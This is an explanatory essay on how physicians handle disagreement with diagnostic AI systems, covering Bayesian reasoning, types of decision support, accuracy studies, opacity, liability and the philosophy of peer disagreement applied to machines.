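# Physician Disagreement with Diagnostic Decision Support Systems

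## Diagnosis with the help of an AI system

A diagnostic decision support system is AI software that offers a diagnosis, or part of the assessment behind one, to a physician who makes the final decision. Sometimes the physician disagrees with the system. For example, a radiologist might read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, as normal, while the system flags a small area as a probable early cancer. The patient has no symptoms, the image is clear, and the software is working as intended. The radiologist looks at the flagged area again and still thinks it is ordinary dense tissue. Whether she sends the patient home or calls her back for a biopsy, she is the physician-in-charge, the person who decides the diagnosis and is responsible for it.

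The ethicists Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel discuss a very similar case in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (2022), which proposes the idea of a "meaningful disagreement" between a physician and a machine. Whether anyone in such a case has made an error, and who owes whom a justification, depends a good deal on how physicians reach diagnoses and how much of that work the software does.

### How physicians reach a diagnosis

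The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a committee of American experts, describes diagnosis as a cycle. A patient notices symptoms and seeks care. The clinician gathers information by taking a history, examining the patient, ordering tests and consulting other clinicians, then interprets it and forms a working diagnosis. This is usually a list of possible explanations, called a "differential diagnosis". If the patient has a given disease on the list, certain other signs should be present, and the clinician can look for them. Once the findings have narrowed the list to one or two candidates, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for all the signs and fits the patient's risk factors. Experienced physicians often recognise a disease on sight instead, such as Lyme disease from its bull's-eye rash.

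Clinicians end the cycle when they have reduced their doubt enough to choose a treatment, even if they are not certain of the diagnosis. Sometimes the treatment itself serves as a further test.

Some doubt nearly always remains, because hardly any sign or test is decisive. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease in whom it comes out positive; its specificity is the share of people without the disease in whom it comes out negative. Very few findings reach 100 percent on either. Kayser–Fleischer rings, coloured rings in the cornea, are a textbook sign of Wilson's disease, and yet physicians have found them in patients with other liver diseases. What a positive result is worth also depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives the relation, with *p* for the prior probability of disease:

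P(disease | positive) = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

A hypothetical system flags mammograms with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Among 1,000 women without symptoms, 10 of whom have cancer, it would flag 9 of the 10 and 99 of the 990 healthy women, so a flagged woman would have about an 8 percent chance of having cancer. Among 1,000 women who have come in with a lump, if 200 have cancer, it would flag 180 of the 200 and 80 of the others, and the chance would be about 69 percent. The physician has to estimate how likely cancer was before the flag, using a history that may be incomplete and population figures that may not fit her patients. Two careful physicians can start from different estimates and therefore disagree about whether a biopsy is worthwhile.

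The National Academies acknowledge that few clinicians do this calculation formally, and clinicians often decide before they have all the relevant information. The OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* estimates that up to 15 percent of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong. That figure includes slow diagnoses as well as false ones, so it is only a rough guide to how often a physician's conclusion is mistaken.

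Software can help at any point in the diagnostic cycle. A chatbot can take the patient's history before the appointment, and an algorithm can sort medical images or measure what is in them. Programs that help produce the list of candidate diagnoses date back to the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock et al., 2020) explains that the classic program matches a patient's characteristics against a computerised store of medical knowledge and presents its assessment to the clinician. Newer programs learn patterns from large collections of past cases, and some use data that no human could obtain or interpret. At the last step, a system can recommend one diagnosis or give a second opinion on a diagnosis the physician has already made, but the physician makes the final decision.

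### Three types of system

Yu, Beam and Kohane's *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2018) introduced a classification of systems by how much of the cycle they take over, which ethicists have since adopted. Kempt and colleagues read it as a scale of "meaningful human control", which roughly requires that people keep enough control over an automated system to be morally responsible for what it does.

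A conventional system receives the patient's data and gives the clinician information to consider. Kempt and colleagues' diagnostic examples are "Ana", a chatbot that guides patients through their medical history, and algorithms that help to take and sort images. An integrative system can also request and collect data on its own, process them, and enter the result in the patient's record. Kempt and colleagues include here programs that work out a diagnostic recommendation largely by themselves but do not make the decision, and programs that extract evidence from images by methods no physician could carry out. A fully autonomous system would gather the evidence, produce the diagnosis and recommend the treatment without a clinician taking part in the decision. Narrow versions exist. Yu and colleagues cite a 2018 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues of an autonomous system that detects diabetic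 eye disease in primary care offices.

The distinction between conventional and integrative systems is less firm than the labels suggest. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal article on automation in medicine, describes a tool that classifies a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or malignant. The health professional then looks at both the photograph and the classification and decides. Judged by how data flow, the tool is conventional, since it works on the image it receives and reports back. But it belongs with the integrative systems if the criterion is how much of the reasoning the software does, which seems to be what Kempt and colleagues care about. Their criterion seems better for studying disagreement, because a physician can disagree with a classification of "malignant" but hardly with a program that only sorts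 images.

This is also the main reason why the debate centres on integrative systems. They produce the kind of conclusions a physician also reaches, but the physician still has a decision to make. Kempt and colleagues left out fully autonomous systems for a different reason. In 2022, they thought the prospect of such systems too uncertain for more than speculation. That reason is now much less convincing, as the next few paragraphs will show. Leaving these systems out still makes sense, because there can be no disagreement with a physician who forms no diagnosis.

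*Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence". A recommendation that is officially advisory may still largely determine the decision if clinicians routinely defer to it or if the hospital's procedures make it awkward to deviate.

### How accurate the systems are, and who uses them

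In October 2026 the journal Science published results for Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which uses large language models to simulate a panel of medical experts. The panel considers possible diagnoses, requests more information and weighs the evidence before answering. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), the researchers turned 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises. Physicians and the AI system began with limited information and could request details or test results, which a second AI program supplied from the original records. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of the journal cases and 80.3 percent of the emergency cases, while generalist physicians averaged 36.1 and 46.8 percent.

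These numbers come from a simulation, in which nobody had to take a history from a frightened patient, and the physicians were generalists facing cases that a hospital might well refer to a specialist. The physicians' score also seems to vary with the set-up. They could consult reference materials in the journal cases. In earlier results that Microsoft announced in 2025, the system scored up to 85 percent and experienced physicians scored less than a quarter of that. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain away, and apart from treatment, the system did on its own nearly everything that the fully autonomous type requires. Physicians may keep an advantage in treatment for now. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) rates doctors as still better at weighing treatment options.

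*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) summarises a study by Zöller and colleagues (2025) that covered 2,100 realistic written cases and more than 40,000 diagnoses. Pooled answers from AI models were more accurate than 85 percent of the doctors, and groups that combined humans with AI did better than either alone, because the two tend to err on different cases. A mistake by one will therefore often show up as a disagreement with the other, which is a sign that the case deserves a second look.

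In an experiment reported by Leivaditis and colleagues, Wang and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to assess 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury, with and without AI support. With support, average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the standard deviation between clinicians fell from 13.1 to 1.9 points. Of the errors that remained with AI support, 45.5 percent came from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

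Other results are poorer. Leon and colleagues gave five language models 15 difficult scenarios from cardiac surgery and had senior surgeons rate the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.920 for understanding the scenario but only 0.507 for patient safety and 0.549 for avoiding invented content. The best of the five was OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Berz cites tests in which machine-learning models of a kind widely used in hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries and did particularly badly on patients whose vital signs were far from normal. There is also little evidence that AI improves patients' health. Leivaditis and colleagues cite a count of 81 AI studies in cardiac surgery up to February 2024, of which only 20 examined patient outcomes.

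Berz writes that AI in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is no longer experimental, and gives prostate scan analysis, lung cancer detection and the rapid assessment of stroke images as examples. The NHS announcements she cites call the prostate project a trial and the lung project a pilot, so her description fits stroke imaging best. The NHS lists 29 compliance steps for a hospital that wants to deploy such a tool and considers 20 of them legally necessary, so a tool that scores well in a journal may not be in use at a given clinic.

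### Opacity, interpretability and radiomics

The radiologist with the flagged mammogram would like to know what in the image made the system flag it, but often she cannot find out. A system is opaque when its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In an older rule-based program, she could have read the rules. A neural network, the type of program behind most modern image analysis, passes the image through a very large number of learned numerical weights, and nobody can restate that calculation as a chain of medical reasons. Even if she could trace the arithmetic, she might not learn why this pattern of pixels should go with cancer, because the network has learned a correlation and contains no theory of the disease.

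Interpretability is the degree to which a user can understand why a system gave a particular output. Even an opaque system can be partly interpretable, and developers add techniques known as "explainable AI" to help users understand its outputs. Berz distinguishes global explanations, which show what generally influences the model's output, from local ones, which concern a single result. For the mammogram, a local explanation might be a coloured overlay on the region that most influenced the result. The radiologist can see from the overlay where to look but not what made the region suspicious, so it helps her little if she has already looked there and seen dense tissue.

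The difficulty is greater with radiomics, the computer extraction of large numbers of measurements from medical images, such as texture, shape and brightness distribution. Many of these measurements are too fine for the eye to detect. Two lumps that look identical to a radiologist may differ in them, and the differences may be associated with different diseases. Kempt and colleagues treat radiomics as the standard example of evidence that a physician cannot obtain without the machine. A full list of the measurements would not solve her problem, because she cannot check them against what she sees. She may understand that the system relied on texture and still be unable to judge whether it was right to.

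### Responsibility, blame and liability

Suppose the radiologist trusts her own reading and sends the patient home, and a year later the flagged area turns out to have been cancer. The question "Is she responsible?" can mean several things.

The physician has to answer for her decision because of her role, and she owes the patient an explanation if asked, however well she did her job. Whether she is to blame depends on how she decided. She may deserve no blame if she studied the area twice and had sound reasons for calling it normal, but she deserves some if she dismissed the flag because her shift was ending. Kempt and colleagues rely on this distinction when they argue that a physician who used the best available knowledge and technology can remain responsible for a misdiagnosis without being blameworthy for it.

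Legal liability, here the duty to pay damages for negligence, has its own rules. Under English law, as Berz describes it, the patient must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the physician's conduct fell below that of a reasonably competent practitioner and that this caused the harm. The radiologist who dismissed the flag may therefore be blameworthy but owe nothing, if the cancer grew so slowly that the year's delay made no difference. Conversely, because courts apply an objective standard and do not adjust it to the defendant's experience, a beginner who did her best can be liable for a reading that few people would blame her for.

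## Mistakes, malfunctions and faultless disagreements

Kempt and colleagues sort conflicts between a physician and a system by their cause. They define a conflict as any mismatch between the diagnosis a physician reaches or expects and the system's output. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, they hold that a conflict can lead to a better diagnosis because it makes people look again and think harder. What the physician should do depends on the cause of the conflict, and they illustrate the possible causes with three patients.

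### Three patients

A physician uses a system for a second opinion in detecting breast cancer. With the first patient, the physician incorrectly records her earlier cancer treatment and plans treatment as if it were her first. The system correctly refers to the earlier treatment. This conflict comes from a mistake, meaning an error by the physician. Operating the software wrongly or misapplying medical theory would also be a mistake.

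With the second patient, the system reports very late-stage cancer with very little chance of a cure. But the patient has no complaints, and it soon emerges that the system misread the images. This is a malfunction because the physician used the system correctly and it still produced a false result.

In the third patient's case, as in that of the radiologist's flagged mammogram, the physician finds no cancer but the system indicates an early one. The physician can see how the system might have reached its result and is not certain enough to dismiss it. Nobody finds an error on either side. The conflict is a faultless disagreement if both conclusions are also defensible on the evidence.

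In the case of a mistake or a malfunction, Kempt and colleagues advise going with the side that made no error. This advice does not help with the third patient, because no error distinguishes the two sides. One of the two conclusions must be false, since she either has cancer or does not, but that does not show that anyone reasoned badly.

The third patient also resembles the second more than the labels suggest. In both cases, a woman who feels well receives an alarming result. In the second case, her feeling well reveals the malfunction because a very advanced cancer would normally cause symptoms. An early cancer often causes none, so the same check is useless for the third patient. Her case may count as faultless only because nobody can quickly show otherwise.

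### The parrot

The system may have flagged the third patient's image for a bad reason. Kempt and colleagues point out that because a system only detects patterns, its conclusion can rest on an arbitrary misreading of some feature of the image. They compare such a system to a parrot that repeats what its owner trained it to say. Someone who expects a dry afternoon does not disagree with a parrot that says "rain".

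They give two reasons for counting such conflicts as malfunctions. Calling them disagreements is implausible because no intelligible process produces the output. It is also undesirable because the physician would then have to defend her diagnosis against what may be only a machine's lack of common sense.

This makes "malfunction" broader than the word suggests, since the program may be running exactly as its developers intended. Suppose one clinic treats sicker patients and its scanner leaves a mark on every image, so a system learns to associate that mark with cancer. The system's flag would be worthless as evidence even if the woman did have cancer, just as the parrot may be right about the rain by chance.

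Taken alone, the parrot argument would make every conflict with a neural network a malfunction, since on this view no such network knows what its patterns represent. Kempt and colleagues do not go that far. They think an integrative system contributes too much to a diagnosis to be treated as a simple tool. Physicians may also come to experience a conflict with such a system as one between two opinions of similar weight, but this perceived disagreement may still turn out to be a mistake or a malfunction. The parrot comparison therefore seems to fit only outputs that rest on nothing medically relevant, whether or not a machine can ever disagree as a colleague does.

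### Where faultless conflicts come from

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) trace disagreements to differences in evidence, in how each side weighs it, and in values. They use a hypothetical case that they drafted with the help of clinical experts.

A 75-year-old patient comes to the emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Untreated embolisms can kill up to 30 percent of patients, and the standard treatment is anticoagulants, or blood thinners. But these can cause serious bleeding, especially in a patient who has bled before. Some studies suggest that clots this small do not always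 need treatment, but the evidence is mixed, and clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

The hospital has a system called PE-TER, which diagnoses embolisms and recommends treatment. It has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as human clinicians. PE-TER can recommend close monitoring without drugs, a short course of anticoagulants, a full dose, or, for massive clots, drugs that dissolve them. For this patient it recommends the full dose. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, recommends close monitoring without drugs.

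Dr. Parker and PE-TER agree that there is a clot, so their disagreement is about treatment, not diagnosis. It comes partly from different evidence. PE-TER compares the patient's data with the data and outcomes of similar patients, and the full dose worked best for those who were stable and otherwise healthy. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and responsive, and she hears that earlier bad experiences have made the patient afraid of bleeding on anticoagulants.

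Part of the disagreement is about how much an old bleed should count against a new clot, which would be unclear even if PE-TER had the patient's full history. Pozzi and colleagues argue that physicians have no objective baseline for which risks are acceptable, so two careful assessments of the same history can use different standards. Values also matter, since both recommendations are cautious but about different harms. A full dose guards against a dangerous embolism, and monitoring guards against a dangerous bleed. One of several possible responses is for Dr. Parker to compromise by prescribing a short course of anticoagulants.

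The physician's wider knowledge of the patient may not be enough to settle such cases in her favour. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long et al., 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries read chest X-rays while speaking their reasoning aloud. For 25,666 images, at least one reader mentioned the patient's clinical context and at least one did not. Readers who mentioned it came closer to the original radiology report than those who did not on 29.4 percent of these images, and further from it on 26.7 percent. Knowing more about the patient therefore seems to have helped only slightly more often than it hurt, though the original report was itself one radiologist's opinion, so a reading further from it was not necessarily wrong.

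Missing information does appear to cause disagreement, though. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met given criteria. The physicians split in 22.5 percent of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical ambiguity had no measurable effect. The physicians were grading written answers, not making diagnoses, and missing context explained only about 3 percent of the variation. But the result suggests that a sensible first step in any apparently faultless conflict is to check whether one side lacks a fact that the other has.

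### A worked example

A mammogram shows a finding with a likelihood ratio of 8, which means that the finding is eight times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. The ratio equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), so a test with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would have it. Bayes' theorem becomes simple when probabilities are turned into odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*):

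odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The physician thinks that about 2 percent of women like this patient have cancer. Her starting odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.020. Multiplied by 8 they become 0.163, which corresponds to a probability of about 14 percent. The system's output reflects a starting probability of 10 percent. Its odds go from 0.111 to 0.889, and the probability comes to about 47 percent. (A neural network need not contain an explicit starting probability, but the share of cancers among its training images can have a similar effect.)

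If a biopsy is worthwhile at a probability of 20 percent or more, the physician, at 14 percent, will advise against one and the system, at 47 percent, will recommend one. They give the finding the same weight, and neither has miscalculated. The physician's conclusion is less secure than the gap between their figures suggests, because any starting probability above about 3 percent would have taken her past the threshold.

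The same conflict can arise in other ways. If the physician and the system both start from 2 percent but the system in effect gives the finding a likelihood ratio of 20, the dispute is about the weight of the evidence. If both arrive at 14 percent but apply different thresholds, the dispute is about values.

| What differs | Physician | System |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 2%, rising to 14%; threshold 20%; no biopsy | 10%, rising to 47%; threshold 20%; biopsy |
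| Weight of the finding | 2%, rising to 14%; threshold 20%; no biopsy | 2%, rising to 29%; threshold 20%; biopsy |
| Threshold | 2%, rising to 14%; threshold 20%; no biopsy | 2%, rising to 14%; threshold 10%; biopsy |

A biopsy threshold reflects a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. A physician with a 20 percent threshold accepts up to four unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At 10 percent, the ratio is nine to one. Examining the image more closely cannot determine which ratio is right. The patient may have a view, since she will bear either harm, but a developer or hospital chose the system's threshold before her visit.

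In practice the physician often cannot tell which row of the table describes her case. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could point to a severe heart condition or to a less urgent stomach or bowel problem. The physician suspects the latter and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the system flags a high probability of a cardiac event and advises immediate admission. The two may be closer on the probabilities than their advice suggests, because a physician could think a stomach or bowel problem more likely and still admit the patient if even a modest chance of a heart attack seemed too much to risk.

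*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a system that looks for pulmonary embolisms on CT scans at a large American hospital group. When the system detects one, it shows an orange alert and a heat map of the suspicious region. Like any system that reports only "flag" or "no flag", it does not show the radiologist whether the probability was high or the threshold was low.

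### When one base rate fits the patient better

The dispute over 2 and 10 percent is faultless only if both figures are defensible. One may suit this patient better, in which case the other side seems to have made a mistake.

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and the disease is more common in some than in others. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a woman from a population in which 3 percent have a heart attack. She may also be a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete, and each of these groups has its own rate. Ideally the physician would use the rate among people who share everything known about her, but nobody has data on that group.

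Some philosophers reply that a probability for a single patient is only the physician's degree of belief. Devanesan answers that this does not help, because a rational degree of belief has to fit the evidence, and the evidence still includes several conflicting rates. Appealing to "clinical judgment" does not resolve the conflict either, unless the term refers to some process that ties belief to evidence.

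Whether someone has erred depends on the information available to them. Suppose the system's 10 percent comes from a hospital clinic where most women had already found a lump, but this woman came for routine screening. The figure is then plainly too high for her, and anyone who knows where the training data came from can say so before a biopsy, so the conflict is a malfunction. If the physician's 2 percent ignores a strong family history in her file, the conflict is a mistake. But if the woman has no symptoms, has one affected relative, and belongs to no group that anyone has studied, both figures may be defensible. Devanesan similarly points out that a physician can know what each of a patient's two drugs does alone without knowing what they do together.

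The embolism case now seems less like a faultless disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues describe PE-TER as comparing the patient with others who were stable and otherwise healthy, but this patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER left those facts out, it used the wrong comparison group, and Dr. Parker is facing a malfunction rather than a difference of outlook.

Data on many patients can also expose an error that nobody could find in a single patient's case. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested a procedure by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein for reconciling two models that give different probabilities for the same people. The procedure takes the people on whom the models differ by more than a set amount and splits them into two groups, according to which model gives the higher probability. It then compares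 each model's average prediction for a group with the actual outcomes. At least one model must be wrong on average about the group, so the procedure corrects a model that is wrong and starts again. Each correction makes the corrected model more accurate, and the procedure stops when the models differ substantially on only a small share of people. On five standard datasets, covering subjects such as crime and credit, the models ended up nearly identical.

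The same reasoning would apply to a physician and a system. Suppose a hospital finds 200 women to whom the physician gave about a 14 percent chance of cancer and the system about 47 percent. If 90 of them turn out to have cancer, the physician's estimate was far too low for such women. If 28 do, the system's was far too high. If 60 do, both estimates were far from the actual rate. A disagreement that was faultless in the individual case can thus reveal a fault in how one side handles such cases, and giving the same estimate after that would be an error.

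Counting confirmed cancers is an incomplete check, because physicians rarely record their probability estimates and a woman they send home without a biopsy may never be counted. Counting also cannot settle a dispute over thresholds, because the number of confirmed cancers does not determine how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer.

### Telling a faultless conflict from a malfunction

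Before the outcome is known, the physician can check for errors where they usually appear: in the patient's file, in the quality of the image, and in whether the patient resembles the people on whom the developers tested the system. If she finds one, the disagreement is a mistake or a malfunction. If she finds none, an error may still exist, especially inside an opaque system. She can therefore call the disagreement faultless only in the sense that she has found no error, and a later discovery can overturn that judgment.

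Some outputs are hard to classify even with full access to the system. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained neural networks on five kinds of medical image. For each kind of image and each network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but they did not always give the same answer for the same patient. The share of images on which at least one copy gave a different answer from the others ranged from 1.2 percent, for blood cells with one design, to 50 percent, for breast ultrasound with another.

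A hospital normally installs one such model. If it calls a woman's ultrasound malignant and an equally good copy would have called it benign, the result depends on a random number that has nothing to do with her. It seems fairer to say that models of this type cannot settle the question from the image, and that a single confident output conceals this, than to call the result a malfunction. The reasoning of the parrot comparison suggests a malfunction, but this copy is as accurate as any other, and no standard test would have identified it as defective.

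Running several copies would at least reveal the problem. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend combining models and passing the case to a human expert when too few of them agree. If the copies disagreed, the physician would know not to rely on the flag. Agreement is only limited evidence that the copies are right, because some images led every copy to make the same mistake.

The image itself may also be a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the X-ray alone, where radiologists would disagree with one another and where they would disagree with an AI system. A faultless conflict over an image is more plausible if experts tend to disagree about images of that kind. Predicting disagreement seems to work less well outside imaging. Borgohain and Mariathas tried it for written answers, and their best predictor scored 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

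Calling an output an error also requires a standard to measure it against. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) separates two kinds of question about AI-written notes. Whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care has a definite answer, so if clinicians disagree, one of them is wrong. Whether a note is complete enough has no definite answer, and the paper recommends keeping the disagreement on record as information. It cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines, showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on which urologist supplied the reference. Treatment advice such as PE-TER's seems closer to the question of completeness, which makes a malfunction there harder to prove.

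Waiting for the outcome often does not show who was right either. In the hospital group that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected about 16 percent of the system's embolism flags. Only 3.8 percent of all patients had another scan within 30 days. Among rescanned patients whose first flag had been rejected, the radiologist and the system agreed that the second scan showed no embolism in 65.4 percent of cases and that it showed one in 30.8 percent. These percentages appear to be based on a few dozen patients at most. A second scan is also weak evidence about who was right the first time, because in the weeks between scans an old clot may have dissolved or a new one formed.

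A biopsy usually settles disagreements about breast cancer, but a pathologist has to interpret it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a finding that pathologists reached 75.3 percent concordance on breast biopsies, but only 48 percent on borderline cases of atypia, where the cells look abnormal without being clearly cancerous. Even an undisputed result does not by itself show that a physician made an error. A physician who put this woman's probability of cancer at 14 percent expected about one in seven such women to have it, and she may be one of them.

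### When both are wrong

Kempt and colleagues say that a disagreement can arise when both sides have good evidence, and also when both sides are wrong. Both can be true of the same disagreement, and the second covers two different situations. The physician may have misread the file while the system misclassified the image. That is both a mistake and a malfunction, and having an error on each side does not make the disagreement faultless. The disagreement is still faultless if both conclusions were well supported by the evidence but the correct explanation was a third one, such as a rare benign condition that the system classifies as early cancer and the physician takes for ordinary tissue.

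In either situation, the advice to trust whichever side made no error fails, and so does any procedure that only chooses between the physician and the system. The physician has to go back to the list of candidate diagnoses and ask what else could explain the findings. Pozzi and colleagues add that each side may be partly right, since many diseases come in stages and grades. A physician who doubts that a tumour is as advanced as the system reports can revise the stage without rejecting the cancer diagnosis. The conflict can also prompt her to repeat a test or gather more evidence.

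When a physician and the system make the same error, nothing prompts her to reconsider. Jongsma and Sand (2022) point out in *Agree to disagree* that two assessments can match for different reasons or by accident, and that nobody can tell whether the match means anything without knowing the reasons. Pozzi and colleagues cite Rosenbacke and colleagues' term "false confirmation" for the worst case, in which a wrong output strengthens a physician's confidence in a wrong diagnosis. The images that all of Lockfisch and colleagues' copies got wrong show how a machine could contribute to this. If such an image also misleads the physician, there is no conflict to classify, and the error may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

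## Whether a system can disagree as a colleague does

Suppose a colleague, rather than a system, had flagged the area on the mammogram that the radiologist reads as dense tissue. She would probably ask what the colleague saw, and she would be less sure of her own reading until she heard the answer. Whether the system's flag should affect her the same way depends on why a colleague's opinion carries weight. Philosophers have written extensively on that question, mostly without machines in mind.

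### Disagreement between equals

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) calls two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they know the evidence and arguments equally well and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. No two people match exactly, so he applies the standard loosely, as people do when they call two friends the same height.

According to the equal weight view, a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a view of this kind with the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends work out in their heads what each diner owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is more tired than usual or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen concludes that each friend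 should consider the two answers about equally likely.

The first friend might object that she did the sum and the answer is $43, so the other friend must have made a mistake. Christensen rejects this argument because it uses the disputed calculation to decide who got it wrong. The first friend needs a reason independent of that calculation. Her feeling of certainty does not help either, since she knew beforehand that both of them would feel certain if they ever disagreed.

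A diner splitting a bill sometimes has an independent reason to discount a friend's answer. If the friend says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, she can keep her own answer. She has checked it against the total, a much safer method than mental arithmetic, and her friend evidently has not. On similar grounds, a physician can dismiss a system's report of very advanced cancer in a woman who feels perfectly well.

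Christensen also gives a medical example that comes close to a faultless disagreement. Two doctors in the same practice examine a seriously ill patient and read the same literature. They consider two theories of the illness, a simpler one and one that fits the data slightly better. The first doctor gives the simpler theory a 65 percent chance and the second gives it 35 percent, and they still differ after a thorough discussion. If the simpler theory calls for an excruciating treatment, Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's opinion just as well as her own.

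He suspects that a body of evidence never supports two different opinions equally well. If so, no disagreement over shared evidence is faultless, because one of the doctors has weighed the evidence badly, even though nobody can tell which. His advice does not depend on this suspicion, because even if several opinions are reasonable, a wide gap between two doctors' opinions suggests that at least one is unreasonable.

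In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that rejecting the equal weight view leads to an absurd result. A radiologist who always sided with herself could look back on 50 disagreements with an equally good colleague, attribute most of them to the colleague's errors, and conclude that she was the better radiologist without checking any outcomes.

### The case for standing firm

In his 2006 paper, Kelly argues the opposite, that someone who has examined the evidence thoroughly can reasonably remain confident even though a peer strongly disagrees.

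Kelly's main complaint about the equal weight view, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), is that it gives the evidence no role. In one of his cases, two people study evidence that makes a hypothesis unlikely. One correctly gives the hypothesis a 20 percent chance, and the other misjudges the evidence and says 80 percent. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50 percent, whatever the evidence was. In another case, the evidence supports 30 percent, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70 and 90. The equal weight view implies that their compromise of 80 is the reasonable opinion.

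By 2011, however, Kelly no longer thinks that a person who has judged correctly can ignore her peers. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom says it is faulty. They are all wrong, but she should still lose some confidence, because she cannot be certain that the mistake is theirs. On his "total evidence view", both the original evidence and people's opinions about it count, and their relative weight varies from case to case.

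On this view, how far the radiologist should move towards a colleague's opinion depends partly on whether she read the image correctly. That advice is hard for her to follow, since she is unsure whether she did. Kelly replies that people who reason well usually have some awareness that they have done so. Kelly and Christensen agree that she should take an equally good colleague's flag seriously, and differ only over how seriously.

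### Kempt and Nagel's argument

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that a diagnostic system cannot be a colleague of this kind. They published the argument before they and Heilinger proposed the idea of a meaningful disagreement. It runs as follows:

1. A second opinion in medicine is the opinion of a peer.
2. Peers resolve a disagreement by exchanging reasons.
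3. A diagnostic system neither gives reasons nor responds to them.
4. A conflict with a system is therefore not a peer disagreement, and a system cannot simply replace the physician who gives a second opinion.

They think a physician cannot ignore the system's output when it contradicts her, because a second opinion is meant to check the first, but she cannot argue with the system either. They propose bringing in another physician whenever this happens.

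### Whether a second opinion comes from a peer

Kempt and Nagel support the first premise with the equal weight view. They cite Kelly's 2011 chapter for it, but Kelly sets out the view in order to reject it. This weakens their argument only slightly, because Kelly also thinks a peer's opinion should count for something.

A bigger difficulty is that many second opinions do not come from equals. Kempt and Nagel themselves mention physicians who consult a colleague for special expertise, hoping that the colleague knows more than they do. Elga extends the equal weight view to advisers who are better or worse than oneself. In Christensen's example, a doctor who knows from long experience that her colleague is slightly more reliable should move more than halfway towards the colleague's diagnosis, even though she finds only her own reasoning convincing. A second opinion can therefore be valuable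 without coming from a peer.

Kempt and Nagel also say that only licensed physicians can be equals in diagnosis. With that restriction, the first premise excludes machines, and the rest of the argument is unnecessary. The restriction is also open to dispute. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients diagnosed with the help of AI should have a right to a second opinion, but that a physician need not always give it.

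### Whether disagreement needs reasons

The argument depends more on the premise about exchanging reasons. For Kempt and Nagel, expertise is the ability to draw conclusions from evidence and defend them. People do not accept an expert's diagnosis just because the expert feels sure of it. An expert can point to a good track record, but Kempt and Nagel call this a "global argument" that does not apply to a particular disagreement. If nobody gives reasons, they say, someone may decide the disagreement in favour of one side without resolving it.

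Lang responded with a commentary, asking in its title whether physicians who request a second opinion are "really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic". Kempt and Nagel's own examples suggest that they often are not. In German breast cancer screening, a second expert automatically checks the first one's reading. If the two agree, neither has to explain anything, and Kempt and Nagel accept this. A patient can also take her scans to another hospital and receive a second diagnosis without the two physicians speaking, and a busy physician may accept a specialist's opinion without asking for reasons.

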